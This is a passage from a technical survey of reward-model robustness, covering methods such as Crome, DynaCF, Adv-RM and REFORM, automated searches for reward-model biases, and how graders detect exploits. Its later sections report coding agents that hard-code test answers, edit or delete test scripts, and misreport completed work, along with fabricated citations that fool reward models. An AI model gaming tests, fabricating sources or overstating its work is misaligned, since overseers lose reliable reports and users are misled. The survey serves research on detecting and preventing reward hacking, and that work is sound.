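The ties contributed little. Leaving them out of the reward model's training data lowered the length-adjusted win rate of a policy trained on its judgements from 52.5% to 51.7%, but raised the policy's overall score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.31 to 8.44.

The gains by category have not replicated well elsewhere. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained RRM as a baseline for their method, using 70,000 pairs from the same collection. With Gemma-2-9B, the average rose from 83.1% to 84.4%, but this time Reasoning improved from 82.9% to 91.4% and Safety fell from 89.7% to 81.0%. With the 2B version, Safety fell from 83.2% to 68.9%. This isn't an exact replication, because Lu and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model and had to substitute a different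 loss for the ties. The labelling rules may also have lowered Safety. They treat a refusal borrowed from one harmful request as irrelevant to another and mark it as the loser, even though a polite refusal suits almost any harmful request.

More seriously, the rules can favor exploits. A response written for the prompt beats one borrowed from another prompt, even if raters had rejected it, because Liu, Xiong and colleagues assume that rejected responses are still acceptable. A rejected response that cites an invented trial, for example, would lose in its original pair but win in up to four new ones. The only causal attribute that borrowed responses teach is relevance, which surface-preserving exploits usually have.

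### Edits to named attributes

Srivastava and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed a method called Crome to teach reward models the other causal attributes too. Crome uses a language model at almost every step. The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash for this and started from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs.

From each question and its pair of answers, Gemini identifies five attributes that matter for that question, then lists what raises or lowers each one. In one published example, the question is a request for a table showing two possible causes of global warming, and the five attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

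For each attribute, Gemini next writes a degraded version of the preferred answer and an upgraded version of the rejected one, with instructions to change nothing else. In the version of the global warming answer with degraded accuracy, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" instead of trapping heat. Each new version is paired with the answer it came from, which is labeled better than a degraded version and worse than an upgraded one. This adds about ten pairs for each original pair. A separate pass-or-fail prompt checks whether only the intended attribute changed.

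Srivastava and colleagues create the tie pairs by moving two answers to an unrelated question. For example, two answers about global warming are equally useless under a request for a pancake recipe, so they are labeled as equally good. The method uses both original and edited pairs. The edited pairs matter because editing a causal attribute tends to change spurious ones too. A clearer answer may also be longer, and under the unrelated question it gets no credit for the extra length.

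Finally, an ordinary reward model filters the new pairs with the same threshold as RRM, keeping those it ranks against the label or with low confidence. These will include pairs with well-hidden faults, but also pairs where the edit failed and the label is wrong. The training set ends up about 3.5 times its original size.

The RewardBench results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs, were as follows (accuracy in %):

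| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

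Crome's advantage over RRM comes mainly from Safety. The Bradley-Terry results matter most for training a policy with a numerical reward. The Bradley-Terry version of Crome averages 2.0 points above RRM, compared with 5.3 for the pairwise version, and scores 3.3 points below RRM on Chat-Hard. With other base models, single training runs give average gains over RRM ranging from 1.1 points (Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise) to 5.5 (Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry). The tables are a safer guide than the paper's text, which gives the largest average gain as 5.4 points in the abstract and 4.5 in one passage of the introduction.

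The researchers also tested the models on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways meant to preserve meaning. Some alterations paraphrase the text or add typing errors, and others put irrelevant text or misleading comments around the answers. The original data was not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description. Crome's pairwise model scored 72.7%, against 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the ordinary model, and it beat the others on 21 of 23 alterations. Much of that lead existed before the alterations. Relative to their RewardBench scores, Crome's score fell by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, so both models were still quite sensitive to the alterations.

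On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, Crome was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model (74.0% against 74.6%). A model that had stopped using spurious cues should show this pattern, because those cues predict preferences only in data from the same source.

In best-of-N selection with 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 as judge preferred Crome's pick to RRM's in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied. On harmful requests from WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, Crome's picks complied 39.4% of the time at N = 32, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the ordinary reward model. Crome's rate was 32.2% at N = 2. Harmful compliance rose with N under all three reward models, but more slowly under Crome.

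Two ablations help explain the gains. In the first, Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a weaker open model, and the RewardBench average was 85.2%. That was still 2.6 points above RRM, so the gains don't depend entirely on knowledge passed down from a strong model. In the second, they varied the ties. Every version with ties beat the version with only upgraded and degraded answers. Ties under an unrelated question gave the best RewardBench score. The best reWordBench score came from a different kind of tie, in which the language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred one in substance but kept the rejected answer's style, and the two were labeled a tie under the original question.

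Labelling two answers a tie under an unrelated question teaches the model to ignore bullet points when both answers are useless. A flexible model could learn that and still favour bullet points when both answers are relevant, which is the case that matters during training. Ties under the original question address that case directly, but they need a rewrite that gets the substance exactly right, and Srivastava and colleagues found that their rewrites didn't always do so.

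### Surface edits as a measurement

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited responses without adding them to the training data. The method edits the surface of the preferred response, measures how much the current model's score changes, and gives the pair less weight if the change is large. Fixed rules make the edits without a language model. They strip headings and bullet points, cut repetition and filler, and replace confident or formulaic phrases with neutral ones. Stricter versions for mathematics and code leave all numbers intact.

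Let m be the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, and let m<sub>k</sub> be its lead after edit k. The sensitivity s of a pair and its weight w in the Bradley-Terry loss are

$$s = \text{average of } |m - m_k| + \mu \times \text{share of edits with } m_k < 0, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$$

where μ is an extra penalty for edits that put the rejected response ahead. Suppose the preferred response leads by 0.6. Stripping its headings cuts the lead to 0.5, and cutting its filler instead leaves 0.4. The average shift is 0.15 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.85. In a second pair, the same two edits turn a lead of 0.6 into 0.2 and −0.2. The average shift is 0.6 and one edit in two has reversed the order. If μ is 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the weight drops to 0.3. The model still learns from the second pair, but less than a third as much as it would have.

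Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. In its Hard split, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. For the Qwen3-4B reward model, accuracy on that split rose from 41.3% to 50.0% and the overall score from 69.0% to 73.1%. Accuracy on the Easy split, where style favours the right answer, barely changed (91.3% to 91.1%). For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the Hard split rose from 49.8% to 54.4% and the overall score from 72.2% to 74.2%.

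These gains are real, but they start from a low base. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to performing at about chance when style favored the wrong answer. The improvement also varied by subject in the 4B model: Safety rose by 8.2 points and Chat by 5.7, but Mathematics rose by only 1.9 and Code by 0.8. Giving less weight to style-driven pairs doesn't supply the knowledge needed to find a mistake in a proof or a program. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, the 8B model's overall score rose only from 67.9 to 68.0.

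When the researchers calculated sensitivity only once, before training, the 4B model's overall RM-Bench score fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts, so its measured sensitivity to the edits is mostly noise. The full method trains the model normally for the first 5% of steps and then recalculates sensitivity throughout the rest of training, which slows training by about 12%.

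Liu, Miao and colleagues also tried adding the edited responses as extra training pairs, with the edited version still preferred to the rejected response. The overall score fell from 73.1% to 72.6%, or to 71.8% when these pairs had more influence. This suggests that rule-based surface edits are better for measurement than for training, perhaps because the rules sometimes delete something useful along with the filler. The result doesn't count against Crome or exploit pairs, in which the edited version often loses.

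### What else changes with an edit

The toy model assumed that only one attribute changed, but in practice a language model changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* how much this can distort a measurement. They took a set of film reviews and put typing errors into 30% of the words in those that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that its first letter switched between vowel and consonant, changing nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typing errors anyway, and in one example the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing originals with rewrites made the reward model appear to penalize opening vowels, when it was reacting to the errors.

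Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. They had GPT-4o change the first letter back and compared the two rewritten versions, both free of typing errors. In the example, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, and across the dataset the apparent effect of the first letter fell to around zero. The correction works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of everything else. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure to build their test pairs.

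The same problem affects training data. If every rejected response is a language model's rewrite and every preferred response is an original, the reward model can learn to penalize signs of rewriting. Crome partly guards against this because the rewrite is rejected when Gemini has degraded a good answer and preferred when Gemini has improved a poor one. A dataset of exploits contains only rejected rewrites unless developers also rewrite the honest responses.

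Some edits also change causal attributes other than the intended one. In the global warming example, Gemini's degraded clarity version deletes the explanations of how each cause leads to warming. This makes the answer shorter and less complete, yet the edit passed the check for unintended changes. A reward model trained on this pair would learn something useful about missing explanations but little about clarity, and it might also learn to prefer longer answers.

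Srivastava and colleagues prove that, with ideal edits, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. Thousands of unnamed cues would then add little to the number of examples a developer needs. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. They say elsewhere in the paper that real edits do change spurious attributes too, which is why they added the ties. The theorem therefore explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it does.

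Edited faults may also be easier to find than real ones. For its questions on factual accuracy, *RewardBench 2* collected some wrong answers that models had produced naturally and others from models told to make subtle errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural. Crome's checking prompt probably adds to this problem, because it requires a degraded attribute to be "noticeably weakened, not subtly reduced". It therefore discards the best-hidden faults, as do the filters that developers use on exploit pairs.

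### Copied, test-gamed and fabricated responses

Most of the gains in these studies concern presentation. DynaCF edits length, formatting, tone and wordiness. Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted five features of style. RRM teaches relevance, but its closer analyses cover length and a planted opening phrase. reWordBench's alterations are meant to leave an answer's substance unchanged.

Crome's accuracy edits come closest to fabrication because they put false statements into otherwise similar answers. The higher Reasoning scores suggest that these and Crome's other edits together help a reward model recognise faulty mathematics and code. But RewardBench has no category for invented citations, copied text or programs written to pass visible tests, so its scores don't measure whether Crome lowers the reward for these.

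The list of attributes is another obstacle, because Gemini generates it from only the question and two answers. For a question about peat bogs it would probably list accuracy, completeness and clarity, and a paragraph copied from a textbook does well on all three. For a leap-year function it would surely list correctness, but it can't write a version that exploits the visible tests without seeing them. To use Crome against exploits, a developer would have to add attributes such as "every cited work exists" by hand, and give the editing model the sources or tests it needs to violate them convincingly.

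Crome would label an honest answer and its fabricated version as a tie when both are paired with an unrelated question, because neither is relevant. This is harmless when the answers differ in clarity or completeness, but an invented trial is still invented when the question changes, and the tie trains the reward model to overlook it in that setting. It would be safer to build ties only from honest answers to the original question, such as two accurate summaries of the same trials, one with a citation after every sentence and the other with the same citations gathered at the end.

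## Can a program search for exploits instead of people specifying them?

A program can find responses that a reward model overrates, even if no one lists faults for it in advance. So far, such programs have mostly found visibly bad text, such as answers with gibberish in the middle. The clearest examples of faults in well-presented responses have come from searching over written descriptions of faults instead of directly over the text.

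The main reason to search for exploits is that people can write only the ones they think of. The legal pairs in *HARVE* contain eight faults that someone listed, but a policy in training isn't limited to those eight. Some written pairs also teach the reward model little because it already recognises their faults. A pair that it ranks correctly with 95% confidence produces a training step only a twentieth of the maximum size. If a search keeps only responses that the reward model scores above an honest one, every pair produces at least half the maximum step.

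Exploits are harder to label when a program finds them. People who plant a fault know that the response is worse, but a high-scoring response found by a program may deserve its score. Each search method therefore needs some other evidence that the response is bad, and the kind of evidence it uses largely determines which exploits it can find.

### Adv-RM

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, take that evidence from a second reward model. In their method, Adv-RM, developed at the chip company NVIDIA, an attack policy learns to write responses that score high on the target reward model and very low on the second one. For a prompt x and a response y, the attack policy π maximises

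$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where R<sub>1</sub> is the target's score, R<sub>2</sub> is the second model's score, and the threshold T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. Both scores are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response below the threshold incurs a large fixed penalty.

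The experiments used a weight λ between 8 and 12. To see why it has to be large, suppose one response scores 6 on the target and 2 on the second model, while another scores 1.5 and −1. With λ = 1, their rewards are 4 and 2.5, so the attack policy would favour the first response, which both models score above zero. With λ = 10, the rewards are −14 and 11.5, so the policy would favour the second, which only the target scores above zero. In a synthetic test, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with unequal weights and 16% with equal ones.

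Experiments in the same synthetic setting show when disagreement between reward models is informative. Bukharin and colleagues trained two small reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. On ordinary responses, the gap between their scores was almost unrelated to quality (a correlation of −0.05). On the attack policy's responses, where the gaps were much larger, the correlation was −0.70. The researchers therefore keep a response only if its gap is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

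Each response they keep becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The preferred half is an answer from the starting policy that the target scores above average, so nobody has to label the pairs. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three of the strongest reward models of the time. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced which response, judged 50 samples per method. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the response higher than another answer but the judge considered the response worse.

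| Target reward model | Example of what scored highly | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Missing punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

By comparison, training a policy on the target's score for three times the useful number of steps produced successful attacks in only 18% to 24% of cases, according to the human judges. The three reward models also had different weaknesses, since attacks transferred weakly at best from one to another, and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

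None of the exploits in the table preserves surface quality. A reader would immediately notice a repeated prompt or a page without full stops, and a short script could find most of the exploits. The gibberish seems to be harder for a language model to detect, given Llama 405B's low figure for the 70B model, and the researchers suspect that such judges can be fooled too. Learning to reject this text is useful, but a reward model could do so without getting any better at recognising an invented trial or a hard-coded test answer.

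The objective steers the attack policy away from well-presented exploits. Suppose an answer citing an invented trial scores 2 on both reward models because both reward citations. With λ = 10, its objective value is 2 − 20 = −18. A dull, honest answer that scores 0.5 on the target and 0 on the second model has a value of 0.5, so training would push the attack policy toward the dull answer rather than the fabricated one. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss faults the reward models share. Reward models trained on similar preference data probably share many of their preferences for length, confidence and apparent support, which surface-preserving exploits rely on. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of Adv-RM and instead train their attacker against an exploit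 detector.

#### Results after retraining

Bukharin and colleagues attacked the three large reward models but retrained only smaller ones built on Llama-3.1-8B. After retraining, the overall RewardBench score rose from 83.29 to 83.99. Chat-Hard improved from 61.2 to 64.0, while Chat fell from 97.2 to 96.1. They chose which version of each reward model to keep by its RewardBench score, so the small rise mainly shows that the added pairs did not harm ordinary judgements.

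The effect on policy training was larger. A policy trained against the new reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary one. Language models and another reward model, rather than people, judged the quality. In the synthetic setting, the policy's best quality was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the later decline.

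About 1,000 pairs gave the best policy in the synthetic setting, and adding more made it worse. The researchers guess that the attack policy's responses are too alike, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits. This would make sense, since a policy trained by reinforcement learning tends to repeat whatever worked.

The whole procedure took 672 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips, three times the 224 hours for ordinary training of a reward model and a policy. Each of the two rounds added 192 hours to train the attack policy and 32 to retrain the reward model.

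### REFORM

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that changes how an existing policy generates text. The policy produces one token at a time, and at each step REFORM uses the reward model's score to choose among the five most probable next tokens. This requires neither a second reward model nor a trained attacker.

To find bad responses that score too high, Pathmanathan and Huang start with a policy π<sup>−</sup> trained on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write what people had rejected. At each position the method picks the token t that maximises

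$$r(x, y_{\text{so far}}, t) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(t \mid x, y_{\text{so far}})$$

where r is the reward model's score for the unfinished response and α controls how much fluency counts. Suppose that one candidate token has a probability of 0.5 and brings the score to 1, while another has a probability of 0.1 and brings it to 3. With α = 1 the totals are 0.31 and 0.70, so the less natural token wins. With α = 2 they are −0.39 and −1.61, and the more natural one wins. Reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for half a sentence are only a rough guide.

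The method can also find good responses that score too low, by starting with a policy trained on the correct labels and picking tokens that lower the score. (The printed formula for this direction would favour improbable tokens, because it minimises the fluency term along with the score. According to the text, the term should keep the response coherent.) Adv-RM has no such step. This step could be useful for exploit training, because a reward model that learns to score citations lower, for example, will underrate honest answers that have them.

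Pathmanathan and Huang used reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B and two preference datasets concerned mainly with safety, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and Peking University's BeaverTails. They created variants for only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. They meant to add only the variants that the reward model misjudged. But both datasets grew by almost exactly 10%, as they would if every selected pair added two variants, so the published sizes may be counts from before that filter.

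#### Fluency

Pathmanathan and Huang measured fluency by perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is low when the model finds a text predictable. Their readability score falls to zero at a perplexity of 400, which is lenient because ordinary English prose usually stays well below 100. When they considered ten or more tokens at each position instead of five, they found more overrated bad responses, but the responses were less readable, so they kept five.

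Even so, the published examples are far from polished. One is a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with capital letters scattered through its words. It scored −1.2, while a response that described how to carry out the attack scored 2.1. Another, which answers a request for help stealing personal data, contains several misspellings and scored 6.0, compared with 3.4 for the preferred response.

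The second example also shows a problem with the labels. The preferred response also explains how to steal the data, so spelling is one of the clearest differences between the two responses. A reward model trained on the pair could learn to penalise misspellings and little else. More generally, the labels are correct only if a policy trained on reversed preferences writes bad responses and one trained on correct preferences writes good ones. The researchers checked this on test examples by having Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate how harmful the responses were, but no people labelled the training pairs.

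#### Results

The retrained reward models were more robust to most rough edits. Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model edit test responses in four ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful words and misspelling them. They measured how often the reward model stopped ranking the preferred response first. In the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average robustness improvement of 35% to 45%. The method did slightly worse on capitalisation. It was more robust overall than RRM, the method that borrows responses from other prompts, and used about a seventh as much training data.

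This test always edits the preferred response. A reward model passes if it still recognises a good answer after the edit makes it clumsy. The figure therefore doesn't measure whether the model gives lower scores to bad answers that look good.

Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Helpful-Harmless data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each set, those drops amount to about three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance. The training procedure mattered much more. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, instead of training a new one on the old and new pairs together, its accuracy on BeaverTails was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Developers who add searched exploits should therefore keep the ordinary preference data in the training set.

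### Searching over descriptions of faults

A search for high reward does not necessarily produce polished text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirement to write natural language. Its attack policy writes a response, a fixed rule swaps each token for another, and the reward model scores the resulting nonsense. The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. With one such rule, the average score of the nonsense rose from −18 to +44 during training. GPT-5's answers averaged +17, and all 800 test responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Strings of random tokens averaged −3 and never beat GPT-5's answers, so the reward model overrates the particular gibberish that the search found rather than gibberish in general.

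*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches the same reward model for faults that can be stated in a sentence. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high ones. For each feature, another language model makes small edits to produce versions of a response with and without it. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, picks the better one. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model favours it and the judge doesn't. The program keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats the process. It then tests the remaining features on new prompts, using three different models to make the edits.

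The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases in seven of them. Ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of prompts. On political questions, the reward model favoured answers with triple spaces between words, a bias as crude as anything in Adv-RM. The program found it by starting from a single response with a typing error and trying variations on the idea of typographical mistakes.

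Another candidate was much closer to a surface-preserving exploit. The program proposed that, on questions about plausible events that never happened, the reward model favours a short, uncited quotation attributed to a named official. The researchers then wrote a broader description themselves, asking for specific invented details that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, a lead that gives a 93% chance of being preferred in the Bradley-Terry model. The judge chose the version with invented details only 16% of the time. This is the best evidence that a search can lead to well-presented fabrication, although people had to recognise the general fault behind the program's narrower description.

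The labels were unusually easy to get here, because any detail about a made-up event must be invented. For real events, a judge without access to sources could be fooled as easily as the reward model. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted known biases to test whether the program would propose them, it did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal in the sampled responses. The program will probably miss an exploit that the sampled models never produce, unless a later variation happens to introduce it.

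Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy looked for biases but didn't retrain the reward model, while He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did both in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, and tested each explanation by adding the named feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Explanations became training data for the explainer if the scores moved as predicted in both cases. On one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's, so about half of the explainer's were still wrong or incomplete.

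He and colleagues used explanations of 50 response pairs to identify six features that seemed to raise scores without improving the answer. These included padding, prestigious-sounding wording, overly firm advice and precise statements of uncertainty. Their example of the last feature adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a plain estimate of 70% accuracy. Nothing in the question supports this small fabrication, but it makes the answer look more careful.

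GPT-4o made the training pairs by adding one of these features to a response that people had already rejected and leaving the preferred response unchanged. The labels are fairly reliable because the rejected response was worse even before the edit. Training on these pairs raised the scores of three reward models on RewardHackBench, a benchmark for reward hacking, from 70.2 to 77.8, from 70.2 to 78.7 and from 76.9 to 78.0. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary preference pairs raised them to 74.8, 76.2 and 77.6, so the features found by search account for 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points, less than half of each gain.

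### Written and searched exploits compared

Searches can find faults that developers probably wouldn't think to list, such as triple spaces. But each search also misses some kinds of fault. The published examples from Adv-RM, REFORM and the searches over descriptions include no test-gamed programs and no copied work presented as original. Beigi and colleagues did search for test-gaming, by training an attacker on coding tasks where it could hard-code outputs or tamper with the tests, and the agents in Terminal Wrench looked for ways past a real verifier. Developers can write pairs that deliberately cover all three families and reuse them for the next reward model, whereas Adv-RM's attacks hardly transfer between models. Neither approach reliably protects against the kinds of fault it leaves out. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across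 Text Scoring Models* that even among simple text edits, training against one kind often does little to protect against another.

Realism depends on whether an exploit looks like good work and whether a policy would ever produce it. Written exploits are better at looking like good work, because the person or model making the edit can copy everything else from an honest response. Searched exploits are ones the reward model really does overrate, but an ordinary policy still may not produce them. Adv-RM's attack policy is trained to make two models disagree, which an ordinary policy is not rewarded for doing, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy warn that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found because the text is too far from what it normally writes.

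Labels are more reliable for written exploits than for those found by search, if someone checks the planted fault against the sources or tests. About one in five of Adv-RM's attacks on Nemotron 340B failed the human check, so training pairs made from them without further review could include a fair number of wrong or doubtful labels. REFORM's labels depend on the policy that wrote the response, and labels in description searches depend largely on a language model's judgement.

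The resources these methods need are hard to compare directly. Two attorneys and three law students worked on the 784 legal pairs in *HARVE*. Adv-RM used 448 extra hours of computing but no annotators, and developers would have to repeat that computing for each new reward model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy spent most of the money for their search on calls to the judge.

The two approaches work better together than alone. A search over descriptions can show which faults a particular reward model overrates, and developers can then write polished pairs containing those faults and check them against evidence. Adv-RM could also be adapted to search for polished exploits directly by replacing its second reward model with a checker that has the cited sources or the hidden tests. An answer with an invented trial would then score high on the target reward model and low on the checker, so the attack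 policy would be rewarded for writing it.

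## Can the grader detect the exploit from what it is shown?

A grader can detect an exploit only if its input, combined with what it already knows, distinguishes the exploit from an honest response. If it can't look up citations, training can't teach it to tell a well-made invented citation from a real one to a work it has never come across. Even sufficient evidence doesn't guarantee detection, since language models often miss exploits that appear in full in the transcripts they read.

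### A hundred citations

Suppose a grader receives 100 answers, each with one plausible citation, and 10 of the citations are invented. The invented ones look no different from the rest, and the grader can't look anything up, so it can do no better than give every answer a 10% chance of having an invented citation. The AUC is calculated by comparing each of the 10 answers that have invented citations with each of the other 90. All 900 comparisons are ties, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is 450/900, or 0.5. If the grader had to flag ten answers, it would on average catch one invented citation and wrongly flag nine real ones.

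More training data would only help the grader estimate the 10% more precisely, because answers that look alike to it get the same score. Training on preference pairs has the same limit. If either response is equally likely to be the fabricated one, a reward model's lowest expected loss on new pairs is 0.69, which it gets by always predicting 50%. It can do better on the training pairs by memorising them, but that doesn't help with citations it hasn't seen.

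In practice a language model has read a great deal and will recognise some works. Say it recognises 40 of the 90 real citations and clears them. The 10 invented citations are now among 60 unfamiliar ones, and the AUC rises to

$$\frac{10 \times 40 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 50}{900} = 0.72$$

Along with this improvement, the grader's suspicion of the other 50 honest answers rises from 10% to 17% because they cite less famous work. Training a policy against this grader would therefore push the policy towards citing famous papers. Partial recognition can also mislead the grader. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder in which fabricated citations often combined real authors' names with fictitious titles.

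A model's memory may still hold more information than its judgements suggest. Naboulsi, whose study of fabricated citations is discussed below, trained a simple classifier on the internal states of an eight-billion-parameter model as it processed its own answers. On new questions, the classifier separated fabricated from real citations with an AUC of 0.89. It did so without any lookup, since the internal states depend only on the text and the model's weights. A classifier trained on general true and false statements failed at the same task, with an AUC of 0.43.

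### What each family requires

A grader needs the source to detect copying. In the peat-bog example, the passage is in the prompt, so the grader can compare the wording. If the same sentences came from a textbook the grader doesn't have, they would look like a clear explanation. With code, the source may not be enough, because two programmers can independently write the same short function. The grader then needs a record of what the agent opened. In August 2026, the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, a public ranking, began giving zero to attempts it flags as reward hacking on one of its benchmarks. According to Naboulsi, its criteria include fetching a reference solution from the web, which the finished program alone might not reveal.

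To detect test-gaming, the grader needs the visible tests, the changes the agent made to the files, or results on hidden tests. A grader that knows the calendar can see that the leap-year function with {1900} is wrong, but it needs the visible tests to see that the error fits them exactly. A list of changes would show whether the agent had edited the tests. Results on hidden tests would show that the function fails, but not why.

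To detect a fabricated citation, a grader has to look it up. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches scholarly databases for the closest real publication, then has a language model compare the citation with the record. It labels the citation as exact, as a real work with wrong details, or as having no matching work. On held-out physics citations, it chose the right label 88.9% of the time, 5.7 percentage points more than the best language model that was simply prompted to judge them. The program doesn't check whether the cited work supports the claim, which would require reading it. A grader also can't assume that a policy with web search cites real pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are fabricated even with search.

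The evidence for an agent's claims about its own work is in the execution log. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. In each of three scripted runs, the score was 100% but only three of the six orders were right. One agent had honestly recorded all six but made mistakes, another had done three and marked all six complete, and the third had done three and removed the others from its report. The final reports don't reliably show which agents cheated, because the honest agent's report overstated its accuracy and the report with orders removed was literally true. Kezendirane told the runs apart by replaying the logged actions with each suspected manipulation undone and checking whether the score fell.

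### Short programs

Graders do well when the whole exploit fits in a short program. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025, revised May 2026) gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each coding agent worked in a folder containing the problem, its own program, a test script and most of the test cases, and could edit all of them. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, and reviewed every submission that any detector flagged.

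| Detector | What it receives | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The program's results on hidden cases | Flagged four honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case; passed three programs by Claude that relied on shortcuts |
| File-edit check | Changes to the test script and test cases | Flagged only correct programs, mostly because Gemini had deleted the script after passing; cannot find answers hard-coded in the program |
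| GPT-5 as judge | The problem statement and the final program | Flagged one honest program on clearly specified problems; missed two exploits on a problem with a faulty test |

The held-out tests flagged 14 submissions. Seven were clear exploits, and three were heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs but don't solve the general problem. Some of Claude's hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests, so a detector that checked only passing programs would have missed them, as it would the failed shortcuts that Jiang and colleagues labelled.

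The language-model judge was the most reliable of the three detectors. On the 145 problems with clear specifications and correct tests, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 each caught every known exploit. This evidence is limited because the judges' test set of Codex and Claude submissions contained only 12 exploits, and the published rates imply that about four of them were on clearly specified problems. Gabor and colleagues also only spot-checked the submissions that no detector had flagged, so the count could omit exploits that every method missed.

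GPT-5's two misses illustrate the information limit. Both involved a problem whose test cases contained a wrong answer. The judge didn't receive the test cases, so a program written to reproduce the wrong answer could look like an honest mistake. Showing the judge the test cases would be an easy fix. Larger projects are harder, and Gabor and colleagues point to another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, where judges did substantially worse on them than on contest problems.

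### Long transcripts

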